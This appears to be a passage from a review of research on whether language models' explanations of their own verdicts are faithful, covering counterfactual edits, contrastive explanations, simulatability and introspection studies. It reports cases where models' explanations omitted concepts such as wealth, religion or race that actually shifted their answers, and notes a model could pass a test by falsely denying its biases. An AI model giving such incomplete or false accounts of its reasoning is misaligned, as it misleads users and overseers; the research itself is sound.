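All three models almost always answered "Undetermined", which is a sensible answer here. When the researchers removed the references to the men's wealth, however, both GPT models often picked the man who was asking for help. Both models had explained "Undetermined" by citing the question's ambiguity, without mentioning wealth, even though wealth was the concept that most affected GPT-4o's answer. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught the models not to choose when a question links a social group to a bad trait.

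The correlation between the two GPT-4o columns is −0.5, and pooling brought it to −0.34, with an interval from −0.92 to 0.28. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question even though it hardly ever mentioned wealth, which had a substantial effect on its answers too, so a model can score high despite a serious omission. Claude's 0.45 means very little because its three effects were all about 0.03 and the correlation depends on tiny differences between them.

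### Why mentioning everything doesn't help

Using a correlation does solve one problem with an earlier test. In 2023, Pepa Atanasova and colleagues proposed inserting a random word into a text and calling the explanation unfaithful if the word changed the verdict but the explanation left it out. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* that a model could pass this test perfectly by repeating the whole input as its explanation.

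They instead correlate influence with mention across many inserted words. In the simplest version, each word either changed the verdict or didn't, and the explanation either mentioned the word or didn't. Suppose researchers insert 100 words, one at a time, and 20 of them change the verdict. Here is how two imaginary models would score:

| | Mentions of the 20 words that mattered | Mentions of the 80 that didn't | Atanasova's test | Correlation |
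|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective model | 15 | 20 | 75% | 0.42 |
| Wordy model | 20 | 76 | 100% | 0.10 |

The wordy model comes out ahead on the older test but behind on the new one, because its mentions give almost no information about which words mattered. A model that mentioned all 100 words would get no credit on the new test, since mentions that never vary can't correlate with anything.

Siegel and colleagues applied this method to 62 models with between 500 million and 72 billion parameters, using 20,000 insertions for each of three sets of questions. Larger models did better. Models trained to follow instructions had no clear advantage over base models of the same size, even though the base models only imitated explanations written by people. Many of the differences between the two groups came from the length of their explanations.

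Imitation may have succeeded because the questions were about common sense, such as which of two sentences is absurd. People and competent models may well answer these for the same reasons, and Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that imitation may be enough in such cases. It is less likely to work for a moral dilemma on which people disagree.

Their finding about size also seems to conflict with Matton's results, in which GPT-3.5 had the highest scores. The wide intervals may explain this. Another possible reason is that the bias questions involve concepts that developers train models to be careful about, while randomly inserted adjectives rarely involve such concepts.

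*Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) reran Matton's method with 20 questions per set and varied the instructions. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.61 on the bias questions when it reasoned before answering, and 0.42 when it answered first and explained afterwards. Explaining afterwards is closer to explaining a holistic judgment, so a real drop would matter here. But the intervals (0.32 to 0.91 and 0.12 to 0.71) overlap widely, so the difference may be due to chance.

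### Ranking concepts in the right order

A less demanding standard considers only the order of the effects, not their sizes. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) call an explanation method order-faithful if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first actually has the larger effect on the model's verdicts. They argue that any faithful method must at least meet this standard.

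Gat and colleagues also proved that methods which compare a text with an altered copy are always order-faithful, provided the altered copies get the right verdicts on average. The guarantee therefore depends on the quality of the edits. On CEBaB, edits written by a language model worked very well. Methods that rely only on patterns in existing data have no such guarantee, because a hidden common cause can reverse the true order without changing the explanation.

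They did much worse on LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues' benchmark of texts with a known origin. LIBERTy contains job applicants' personal statements, interviews with nurses about their work, and forum posts about symptoms. For each set, the researchers wrote equations that determine the values of the concepts. In the job applications, for example, gender affects education and work experience. GPT-4o then wrote each text from these values, a writer's persona and a template.

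To create a counterfactual case, Toker and colleagues changed one concept, such as gender, and recalculated everything that depended on it while keeping the same random noise. GPT-4o then wrote the text again with the same persona and template. They call the result a structural counterfactual because it follows from the equations rather than from an editor's idea of what should change.

They graded tools that explain a model from outside, not the model's explanations of itself. The best tool looked for existing texts that resembled the original but had a different value for the concept, and compared the model's verdicts. It ordered pairs of changes correctly 74% of the time, and its average error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect. Using a language model's edits instead gave the correct order only 49% of the time, with an average error of 0.55. Toker and colleagues suggest that such edits had looked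 good on CEBaB because people and language models edit short reviews in similar ways.

But the two benchmarks also measure different effects. If changing an applicant's gender also changes her education, a judge that ignores gender may still change its verdict. LIBERTy counts this as an effect of gender. That is reasonable for measuring how gender affects applicants' chances overall, but it is a poor standard for explaining the judge's verdicts. Matton and colleagues keep all the other concepts fixed, which is better for finding out what the judge responded to. An editing model may also have scored badly on LIBERTy partly because it had to guess how the equations would change the applicant's education.

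### What single changes leave out

When the missed meeting involves both a broken promise and an emergency, removing the promise lowers the score from 1 to 0, and removing the emergency raises it to 6. The emergency therefore has the larger effect on this verdict, so a faithful explanation should give it more importance than the promise.

These two edits don't reveal how the concepts work together. Imagine another judge who agrees on those three cases but gives a 5, not a 0, when there was neither a promise nor an emergency:

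| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Promise and emergency | 1 | 1 |
| Emergency only | 0 | 0 |
| Promise only | 6 | 6 |
| Neither | 0 | 5 |

The second judge thinks missing a meeting is bad in itself. For this judge, a promise always adds 1 and an emergency always subtracts 5, so the two don't interact. For the first judge, the emergency matters only because there was a promise. Changing one concept at a time can't distinguish the two judges, because neither edit produces the fourth case.

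The bake-sale question contains a similar interaction. When the text mentioned the men's wealth, what they were doing had almost no effect on GPT-4o's choice. When the wealth was removed, GPT-4o often chose the man who was asking for help, so what the men were doing evidently could affect its choice. The effect of 0.03 is correct for the original question but would be misleading as a general description of GPT-4o.

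A worse problem arises when a verdict has two causes and either would have been enough. Suppose a manager lied to a client and also stole from her, and a model's verdict is that he acted wrongly. If we remove only the lie or only the theft, the verdict stays the same. Both concepts therefore have an effect of 0, which implies that neither mattered. The explanation "he lied to her and stole from her" would look unfaithful, even though it may be right.

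Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is a well-known problem for the view that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) notes that neither of two sufficient causes passes that test. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that researchers who study the insides of neural networks systematically miss causes for the same reason. Siegel and colleagues list overdetermination as a limitation of their own test, since an inserted word may add a second good reason for a verdict the model would have reached anyway.

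A finer scale can show the effect of removing one wrong, for example if the model gives the manager a 9 for both wrongs and an 8 for either one alone. This fails if one wrong already earns a 10. The researchers could also remove both wrongs at once, or start from an innocent version of the story and add one wrong at a time. Adding only the lie would show that it is enough for condemnation. *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021) presents a similar method for images, a tool that reports each region sufficient by itself for the model's classification.

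Dishonest explainers can exploit the opposite situation. Suppose a lender would have approved an applicant if either her income had been higher or she had belonged to a different ethnic group. The lender can truthfully say that a higher income would have got her the loan, and not mention ethnicity. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) warns that counterfactual explanations can conceal bias in this way. Changing one concept at a time works well here, because a tester who changes only the applicant's ethnicity will discover the bias.

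The design therefore works best in borderline cases, where a single change can change the verdict. The bias questions suited the design because they were deliberately ambiguous. But many moral verdicts that people care about are not borderline, and an act that is clearly wrong is often wrong for several reasons.

### Related concepts and bad edits

Exam questions often contain several clues that point the same way. One medical question describes an anorexic 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, calls herself "a fatty" and refuses hospital meals. Removing the statement that she is anorexic had little effect on any of the three models (0.04 at most), although their explanations always mentioned it. Matton and colleagues suspect that the models could still infer the eating disorder from the other details. If so, the edit did not remove the concept, and the explanations may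 have been right.

This excuse doesn't account for why none of Claude's explanations mentioned that the woman was alert and oriented. Removing that detail from the question had the largest effect on Claude, 0.32, and changed its preferred treatment from cognitive-behavioural therapy to in-patient psychiatric care. Overlapping clues can make an important concept look unimportant, but they don't explain why removing this one changed the answer so much. In experiments of this kind, omitting a concept with a large effect is usually stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than mentioning one with a small effect.

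Replacing a concept is often safer than removing it. If an experiment deletes a candidate's race from the text, the model may guess it from the candidate's name. The model has less reason to guess if the experiment changes "Black" to "White" instead.

Edits can also go wrong in simpler ways. Matton and colleagues checked 50 edited questions from each set by hand and found errors in 6% of the bias questions and 10% of the medical ones. In one question, GPT-4o removed the word "man" to hide a patient's gender but left "he" and "his" in the text. In another, it was supposed to swap the races of a Black man and a White woman but also swapped their genders. That edit had an effect of 1.24 on GPT-4o's own answers, while swapping or removing only the genders had an effect of 0.51, so the 1.24 can't measure the effect of race alone.

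An automatic check can catch some of these mistakes. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) accepts an edit only if a language model confirms that the intended concept has changed and the others have not. In its example, an edit that changes a papaya from soft to firm must keep it bright orange. The check is only as reliable as the model that performs it, and someone must first list the other concepts.

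### Mentioning a concept and giving it weight

Even with perfect edits, researchers have to decide what counts as mentioning a concept. Siegel and colleagues searched for the inserted word, so an explanation that used the word only to say the detail was irrelevant counted as a mention, but one that used a synonym did not.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They used one language model to suggest concepts that might matter and another to judge whether the tested models' reasoning cited a concept as a justification. They reported a concept as a hidden bias if it shifted the decisions significantly in one direction and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision had flipped.

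One test added a sentence about the applicant's religion to 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where its decision had flipped. For one applicant, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version of the application and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

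The explanation in that pair may not be false. The researchers collected only one response per version, and a model's decision on a borderline application can change by chance, in which case religion had no part in the change. The net shift of 3.7 points across 2,500 applications is good evidence that religion affected some decisions, but it can't show which ones. A net shift also misses any concept that helps half the applicants and hurts the other half. Matton's measure would detect such a concept, because it measures the size of each effect regardless of direction.

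The two groups also disagree about denials. If a model writes that religion was not a factor, Arcuschin and colleagues count this as citing religion, so their test doesn't report a hidden bias. That makes sense if the aim is to alert someone reading the reasoning. But it is too lenient as a test of faithfulness, because a model could pass by falsely denying every bias it has, and training a model to pass might teach it to do so. Matton and colleagues instead told their helper model not to count a concept if the explanation implied that it had no influence.

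None of these tests records how much importance an explanation gives to a concept. A model could explain the 1 for a broken promise in an emergency as "mostly because of the emergency, and slightly because of the promise" or as "mostly because of the promise, and slightly because of the emergency". Only the first explanation fits the effects of 5 and 1, but both would get the same marks because they mention the same concepts. Counting how often a model mentions a concept over 50 explanations is not a good substitute either, because the model could mention the promise every time and always call it a minor consideration. Asking the model for a numerical weight, as Morris and colleagues did when they asked people about homes and movies, would avoid this problem.

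## Contrastive explanations and predicting verdicts on similar cases

Sometimes the easiest way to get a more precise explanation is to ask a more precise question. If a user asks "Why did the missed meeting get a 1?", the model has to infer what they want to know. Asking "Why a 1 rather than a 6?" specifies an alternative verdict, called a foil, and the answer is a contrastive explanation.

### How the foil selects the cause

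In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton describes two explanations of a famine in India. A farmer blames the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for not storing enough food. Lipton thinks they are answering different questions. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why India had one when other countries with a drought did not.

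The missed meeting works the same way. The person who broke a promise in an emergency got a 1. She got a 1 rather than a 0 because she had promised to come, and without the promise the score would have been 0. She got a 1 rather than a 6 because of the emergency, and without it the score would have been 6. The emergency can't explain why she got a 1 rather than a 0, because removing it raises the score.

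Both answers describe real effects, unlike the Shapley values of 3.5 and −2.5. Choosing a foil is much like choosing a baseline for attribution scores, but the words "rather than" make the choice explicit.

Lipton rejected two other accounts of contrastive explanation. One holds that we explain why something happened and then add that it ruled out the foil. But suppose Smith contracted paresis, a brain disease that untreated syphilis can cause, and Jones did not. Smith's illness did not prevent Jones from getting paresis too, yet we can still ask why Smith got it rather than Jones.

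The philosopher David Lewis proposed the other account, in which an explanation cites a cause of what happened that would not have caused the foil. In his example, he went to Monash University rather than Oxford because Monash had invited him. Lipton replied that if Oxford had also invited Lewis, Monash's invitation would still meet Lewis's condition but would no longer explain the choice.

On Lipton's own account, a contrastive explanation must cite a cause that was present in the actual case and has no counterpart in the foil's case. Syphilis explains the contrast if only Smith had it, but not if both men did. Controlled experiments use the same logic, which John Stuart Mill called the method of difference. Factors that the two cases share can't explain the difference, whether or not anyone knows about them.

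This makes contrastive explanations short and often more useful than complete ones. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke. A complete explanation of the smoke would include many things the engine needs to run, so a mechanic who removed one of them might only break the car. The mechanic needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

Lipton thought that when we compare Smith with Jones, we often want to know how Smith's own history would have differed if he had stayed healthy. We can't observe that, and the question is vague, because he could have stayed healthy in many ways. Naming Jones makes the question more definite by holding fixed whatever the two men share. With a language model, researchers can come much closer to comparing a case with itself, because they can give the model the same case again with one feature changed.

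He left open what to say when several differences matter at once. For the manager who both lied to a client and stole from her, we have to name both wrongs to answer "Why wrong rather than acceptable?" For some foils, none of the features that vary explains the contrast. No version of the missed meeting scores a 5, so we can't use the table to explain why the score was 1 rather than 5.

### Foils in a text classifier

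Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, turned this idea into a method for language models. In one example, a model reads a short biography and predicts the person's job. A mention of a medical center is a reason to choose "dentist" over "accountant", but not over "surgeon".

Their method applies to classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels. The classifier turns a text into a list of numbers, h, and scores each label by multiplying h by that label's weights, w, and adding up the results. The gap between the chosen label and the foil is therefore:

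score(chosen) − score(foil) = (w_chosen − w_foil) · h

Only the part of h that lies along the direction w_chosen − w_foil affects this gap. Jacovi and colleagues kept that part and discarded the rest. They also removed a feature, either by masking words or by erasing information about a concept from h, and calculated how much this changed the following ratio:

p(chosen) / [p(chosen) + p(foil)]

Suppose removing a feature lowers the chosen label's probability from 60% to 30% and raises the foil's from 20% to 30%. The chosen label's share of the two labels' combined probability falls from 0.75 to 0.50, so the feature's effect against that foil is 0.25.

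They tried this on a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Such classifiers tend to answer "follows" when all the important words in the second sentence also appear in the first. Erasing information about this overlap had an effect of 0.433 when the foil was "neither", but only 0.006 when the foil was "contradicts". The shared words therefore helped explain why the classifier answered "follows" rather than "neither", but not why it didn't answer "contradicts". An explanation that cited the shared words without a foil would not have shown this difference.

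The erasing procedure works on the final list of numbers and removes only information that a linear formula can detect. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a concept that shows no effect there may still have had one in an earlier layer.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) extended the approach to models that predict the next word, which have far more possible foils. It also distinguishes contrastive explanations, which give the reason for one output instead of another, from counterfactual explanations, which describe how to change the input to make the other output more likely. In the missed-meeting example the two are nearly the same, since "because of the emergency" implies that removing the emergency would restore the 6.

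### Asking models what would change their verdict

That implication makes a contrastive explanation easy to test, because we can remove the emergency and see whether the score becomes a 6. Researchers have also asked models to write the changed case themselves, as in the example of the biology graduate's résumé.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, did this with seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, then tried to rewrite the question so that its answer would change to a given target. It then answered the rewritten question, either in a fresh session or with the earlier conversation still in view. The table shows how often two of the models reached the target.

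| | Llama 3.3 70B: fresh session | Llama: earlier conversation in view | Mistral Small 24B: fresh session | Mistral: earlier conversation in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions about people | 90% | 77% | 84% | 90% |
| Predicting income | 67% | 99% | 53% | 99% |
| Maths problems | 13% | 61% | 0% | 86% |

The decisions about people, such as whether to give someone a loan or a medical treatment, come closest to holistic judgments. Five of the seven models reached the target on these decisions in 84% to 90% of fresh sessions.

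The maths failures are less informative about self-knowledge, because a model has to solve the new problem correctly to know which number to change. In one case, a Llama model had to change a problem about a box of sweets so that the answer became 25. It changed 2 pounds of jelly beans to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, and then answered 26.

Both models reached the target on the same maths problems far more often when the earlier conversation was in their context. They may have been giving the answer that the conversation showed the user wanted, so this kind of test needs a fresh session.

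Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also asked models to name the reasons for their first answer and then change only those. On the decisions about people, Llama 3.3 70B made much smaller edits under this instruction, but its success rate fell from 90% to 47%. Either it had named the wrong reasons or it hadn't changed them enough. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses the same three stages and compares instructions with and without this extra step.

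### The smallest change that would be enough

We may learn little from an edit that changes the verdict. A lender who says "I would have approved your loan if you were a billionaire" is probably right, but the applicant learns almost nothing about how the lender decides.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, therefore asked models for the *smallest* change that would change their verdict. To know the right answer, they used cases with only two to four features and collected each model's verdict on every possible combination. One set combined 80 ages with 24 levels of education, and the model judged whether each of the 1,920 people earned more than $50,000. The other sets were about house prices and heart disease.

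When the seven models were allowed to make any change, they nearly always succeeded, but they changed far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but when it had to describe a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest one available (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) in 46% of cases. Across all models and sets, only 2.9% of the edits were the smallest that would have worked.

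When the instructions asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On the income questions, their average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. They found the exact smallest change 14.9% of the time, and no model did so more than 32% of the time on any set.

Mayne and colleagues looked for simple reasons for these failures. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed edits still failed under every wording, so most of its failures didn't seem to come from random variation in its verdicts, which would have left no stable boundary to find. Poor arithmetic wasn't the full explanation either, since o3 could always tell which of four houses was closest to a given one.

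They then read 30 samples of written reasoning from a DeepSeek model. The model calculated the sizes of possible changes but never checked whether each change would alter its own verdict. It described the boundary as if the boundary belonged to another system. Explicitly telling the model to predict its own verdicts raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

This is good evidence that these models, which newer ones have since replaced, didn't know exactly where their verdicts would change. It is weaker evidence that their ordinary explanations were false. A person may know that she judges lateness more harshly the longer it lasts without knowing whether she would first call it rude after 11 minutes or 14. Similarly, a model could be right about which features matter, and roughly how much, but wrong about thresholds. The missed meeting example involves no threshold, because there either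 was an emergency or there wasn't. But an applicant who is told that another $2,000 of income would be enough, and is rejected again after earning it, has good reason to complain.

### Measuring simulatability

The tests above check one changed case, which the model wrote. Simulatability tests are broader, because an observer uses the explanation to predict the model's verdicts on other cases.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tested whether people could use a model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to related questions. It measured how varied the questions were for which an explanation let people make a prediction, and how often those predictions were right. How well an explanation helped people predict the model's answers did not correlate with how plausible they found it, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make its verdicts easier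 to predict.

An observer may also predict well without any explanation, so accuracy alone isn't enough. Normalized simulatability gain corrects for this by dividing the improvement by the largest improvement that was possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the normalized gain is 0.09/0.30 = 30%. A rise from 90% to 99% is also 9 points, but the normalized gain is 90%. If explanations mislead observers and accuracy falls from 70% to 64%, the normalized gain is −20%.

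Mayne and colleagues introduced this measure in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, their 2026 study of 18 models. Each model judged a case and explained its verdict, including a list of the most important factors. Five models acted as observers. An observer received the case, the verdict and a second, similar case, and predicted the model's verdict on the second one with and without the explanation. The study used 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets, which covered three medical questions, employees who might quit, people's incomes, bank marketing and moral dilemmas.

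Every model's explanations helped on average. The smallest Qwen 3 model had the lowest normalized gain, and Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, had the highest, at 36.5%. The table gives some of the results. Its last column shows how often all five observers predicted the wrong verdict after reading the explanation.

| | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five observers wrong |
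|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Gains rose steadily with the size of the Qwen model, but only up to a modest size, and letting a model reason for longer made little difference. For the Qwen models, the explanation written for the user helped more than the chain of thought, which was about five times as long. Explanations raised observers' accuracy by 11.9 points when the model rated its own confidence as high and by 4.5 points when it rated it as low, even though high-confidence answers were no more likely to be correct.

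Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict the second verdict incorrectly after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The name is too strong for some of these cases, because the definition includes explanations without which all five observers would still have been wrong.

In one clear example from the income questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female manager earned more than $50,000, and gave her occupation as the main reason. It then predicted that an otherwise identical Black, divorced manager did not. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. The test let two features vary at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Across the whole income set, changes in education and occupation were more likely than other changes to produce a misleading explanation,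 but changes in race or sex were not.

### Moral dilemmas and swapped genders

Of the seven sets, the moral dilemmas are the closest to a pure holistic judgment, and they had the lowest average gain (6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes). They came from Moral Machine, an experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Explanations from every Gemma 3 model made observers less accurate on these dilemmas, with a normalized gain of −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B.

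In one dilemma, the car could carry on into a barrier and kill the four men on board, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to carry on. They explained that a car should not swerve into pedestrians when the number of deaths is the same. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that carrying on would kill four women and swerving would kill four men, both models chose to swerve.

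The models may have been protecting women without saying so, but each model answered each version only once, so the switches could be chance. If both models had been choosing at random, there would still have been a one in four chance that both would switch, and the researchers could have picked many other examples. Repeating each version many times would settle whether gender mattered. The explanations look bad in either case, because a model that was choosing at random was not following a principle against swerving.

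Randomness may be one reason for the low score on dilemmas. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing "arbitrarily only to fulfill the requirement to choose". This explanation may have been true, but it can't help an observer predict the next choice, so it earns no credit on a test based on single answers.

Mayne and colleagues are cautious about comparing the seven sets because they differ in many ways. For example, the dilemmas were computer-generated, while most of the other cases came from real records. But a follow-up test on questions about social stereotypes also gave low gains, of 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. These are only two sets of questions, but both suggest that results from medical and business predictions overstate the gains to expect for moral and social verdicts.

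### Own and borrowed explanations

An explanation might help an observer because it contains sensible remarks about the case, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same verdict on the same case.

| | Own explanation | Borrowed explanation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
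| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(Some differences don't match exactly because of rounding.)

One example shows where the difference can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's main reason was that she had been there for less than three years, while Sonnet's was that her salary and position were low for someone of her age and education. In the second case, she had a higher degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted both verdicts correctly when they saw each model's own explanation, and incorrectly when the explanations were swapped.

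Mayne and colleagues take the differences as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decision process. But explanations borrowed from other models produced 88% to 95% of the gain that a model's own explanations did, so most of what helped the observers was not specific to the model they were predicting.

The comparison also put the outsider at a disadvantage. The borrowed explanation came from a model that was explaining its own verdict and had seen none of the other model's. By contrast, the human observers in Morris and colleagues' study saw all 100 of a participant's choices before estimating that person's weights. An outsider who had seen a hundred of GPT-5.2's verdicts on employees might well have noticed how much weight it gave to length of service. The result shows that a model's own explanation contains some information that a stranger's lacks, but it doesn't rule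 out that an outsider could get this information by studying the model's behaviour.

The advantage may have other causes. In their post about the study, the researchers suggest that models may observe their own reasoning or may have learned facts about themselves during training. A model may also apply the same opinions when it judges and when it explains. Someone who believes that new employees are the most likely to quit will predict that a new employee will leave and, if asked why, will mention how new the employee is. Neither answer requires observing one's own thinking. Access to written reasoning can't be the only source of the advantage, because the Gemma 3 models had no such reasoning and still did 1.7 points better with their own explanations.

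If the aim is only to find a faithful explanation, it doesn't matter which of these is right. The advantage was smallest for moral dilemmas, at 0.9 points.

### Human readers

The observers in that study were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested 28 people. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no factual question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted its answer to a related question.

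Explanations raised people's accuracy at predicting the model from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of about 5%. With around 700 questions, such a small difference could easily be due to chance. People's confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, so the explanations made them feel that they understood the model much better.

Language models in the same role appeared to gain far more, about 31 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Part of this gain may come from how the researchers measured accuracy. The models could decline to guess, and on one type of question the weaker model started at only 40.5%, worse than coin-flipping. If every refusal counted as a mistake, an explanation could raise the score just by making the model willing to guess. We therefore can't assume that explanations that help language models also help people.

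The participants' comments show how explanations helped or misled them. They did best when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. One participant switched from a correct guess to a wrong one after reading an explanation of whether mail carriers have a dangerous job. The explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and the participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

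### How the test affects the score

How much an explanation helps depends heavily on the choice of second case. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised people's accuracy by 6 points when the new question added background facts, but lowered it by 2 points when GPT-3.5 had written the new question. A true explanation, such as "the emergency lowered the score", doesn't help if nobody in the test cases made a promise.

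Predicting a model's verdict on a very different case requires knowledge that the explanation was not meant to cover. Mayne and colleagues discuss a model that explains why a hummingbird outweighs a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer also needs the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight. The researchers therefore limited most pairs of cases to two differences. For pairs that were further apart, the normalized gain for Qwen3-32B fell.

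The score also depends on the observer. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as an observer from 65.0% to 76.9%, but raised Gemini 3 Flash's only from 79.4% to 84.2%. Gemini could already guess more of the verdicts without them. A completely faithful explanation would produce no gain if it contained only what observers had already assumed, so a low gain is not in itself evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. The five observers agreed fairly well on which models gave more helpful explanations, so the rankings are more reliable than the percentages.

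Some of the gain came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict changes that didn't happen. When the second verdict was the same as the first, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. Almost any reasonable explanation might have this effect, because it draws the observer's attention to the main reasons for the verdict, which still apply. This could partly explain why borrowed explanations did so well.

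Random variation in the judge's answers also limits the score. If a model would answer "yes" to a case 60% of the time, an observer can't know its answer on a particular occasion, whatever the explanation. Randomness accounted for less than half of the shortfall in the two models that Mayne and colleagues checked, but it could matter more for a close moral dilemma. Researchers could avoid the problem by asking observers to predict how often the model will answer "yes" and comparing their predictions with the actual rate over many repeated answers.

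### Predicting well from a false explanation

A high gain doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful either. Hong and Roth say that an explanation can improve predictions even if the model made it up after reaching its verdict. As the missed meeting showed, an explanation that invents steps can still lead to perfect predictions. This problem is limited for holistic judgments, because a faithful explanation of one has no steps to describe. Predictions on well-chosen cases test an explanation's claims about the features fairly directly.

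The problem is worse when two features nearly always occur together. Suppose a model predicts who will quit from salary alone, but its explanation cites seniority. In real company records, executives rarely have low salaries, so an observer who believes the explanation will still predict most verdicts correctly. An executive on a low salary would expose the mistake, but Mayne and colleagues give this combination as an example of an unrealistic edit that their method avoids by using real records. They are right that odd cases can produce odd behaviour, but excluding such cases lets an explanation that cites the wrong feature pass the test.

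Training models to write explanations that help observers predict them could make high scores harder to interpret. Mayne and colleagues are enthusiastic about such training and mention a 2026 paper by Hase and Potts that makes progress on it. The training might make explanations more accurate, but if it also changed how the model judges, the model could score higher by following simpler rules that are easier to describe. The explanations might then faithfully describe cruder judgments than the ones people wanted to understand. Comparing the model's verdicts before and after training would show whether this had happened.

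## Experiments on models with known preferences

To test an explanation, researchers usually have to estimate how the judge weighs the features. If the estimate disagrees with the explanation, the error may be in the estimate, for example because its formula leaves out an interaction between features. With language models, experimenters can avoid this problem by training a model to have a preference they chose, so they know in advance what a correct report would be.

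Researchers can also train a model to have an odd preference, such as a preference for noisy homes. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices by citing whatever would plausibly have caused them. Such guesses are often right, because most people do prefer a quiet home, but a plausible guess about this model's preference would be wrong.

### Predicting one's own answers

Two earlier kinds of experiment led to this design. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model has information about its own behaviour that another model can't learn by studying that behaviour. The researchers gave a model a short task, such as continuing a list of animals. In a separate session, they described the same task and asked about a property of the answer the model would give, such as its second letter. The model had to reply without a chain of thought. Untrained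 models did this poorly, so the researchers trained each one on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

This second model had much more information than the outside models in Mayne and colleagues' study, which had seen none of the other model's verdicts, but it still predicted the first model less accurately than the first model predicted itself. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time on new tasks, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o more than 10,000 examples of Llama's behaviour hardly improved its predictions.

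*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that such a gap could come from differences between the two models rather than from introspection. GPT-4o may be bad at predicting answers unlike its own.

Even if the advantage is real, it may matter little. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates itself, working out the answer it would give and then reading off the second letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. A model could also predict that it would give the missed meeting a 1 just by judging the case, without knowing that the emergency mattered.

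One of their tests came closer to asking for an explanation. The models had to predict whether a hint, or a follow-up question such as "Are you sure?", would change their answer. Llama predicted this correctly for itself 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o was slightly more accurate about Llama, at 76.5%.

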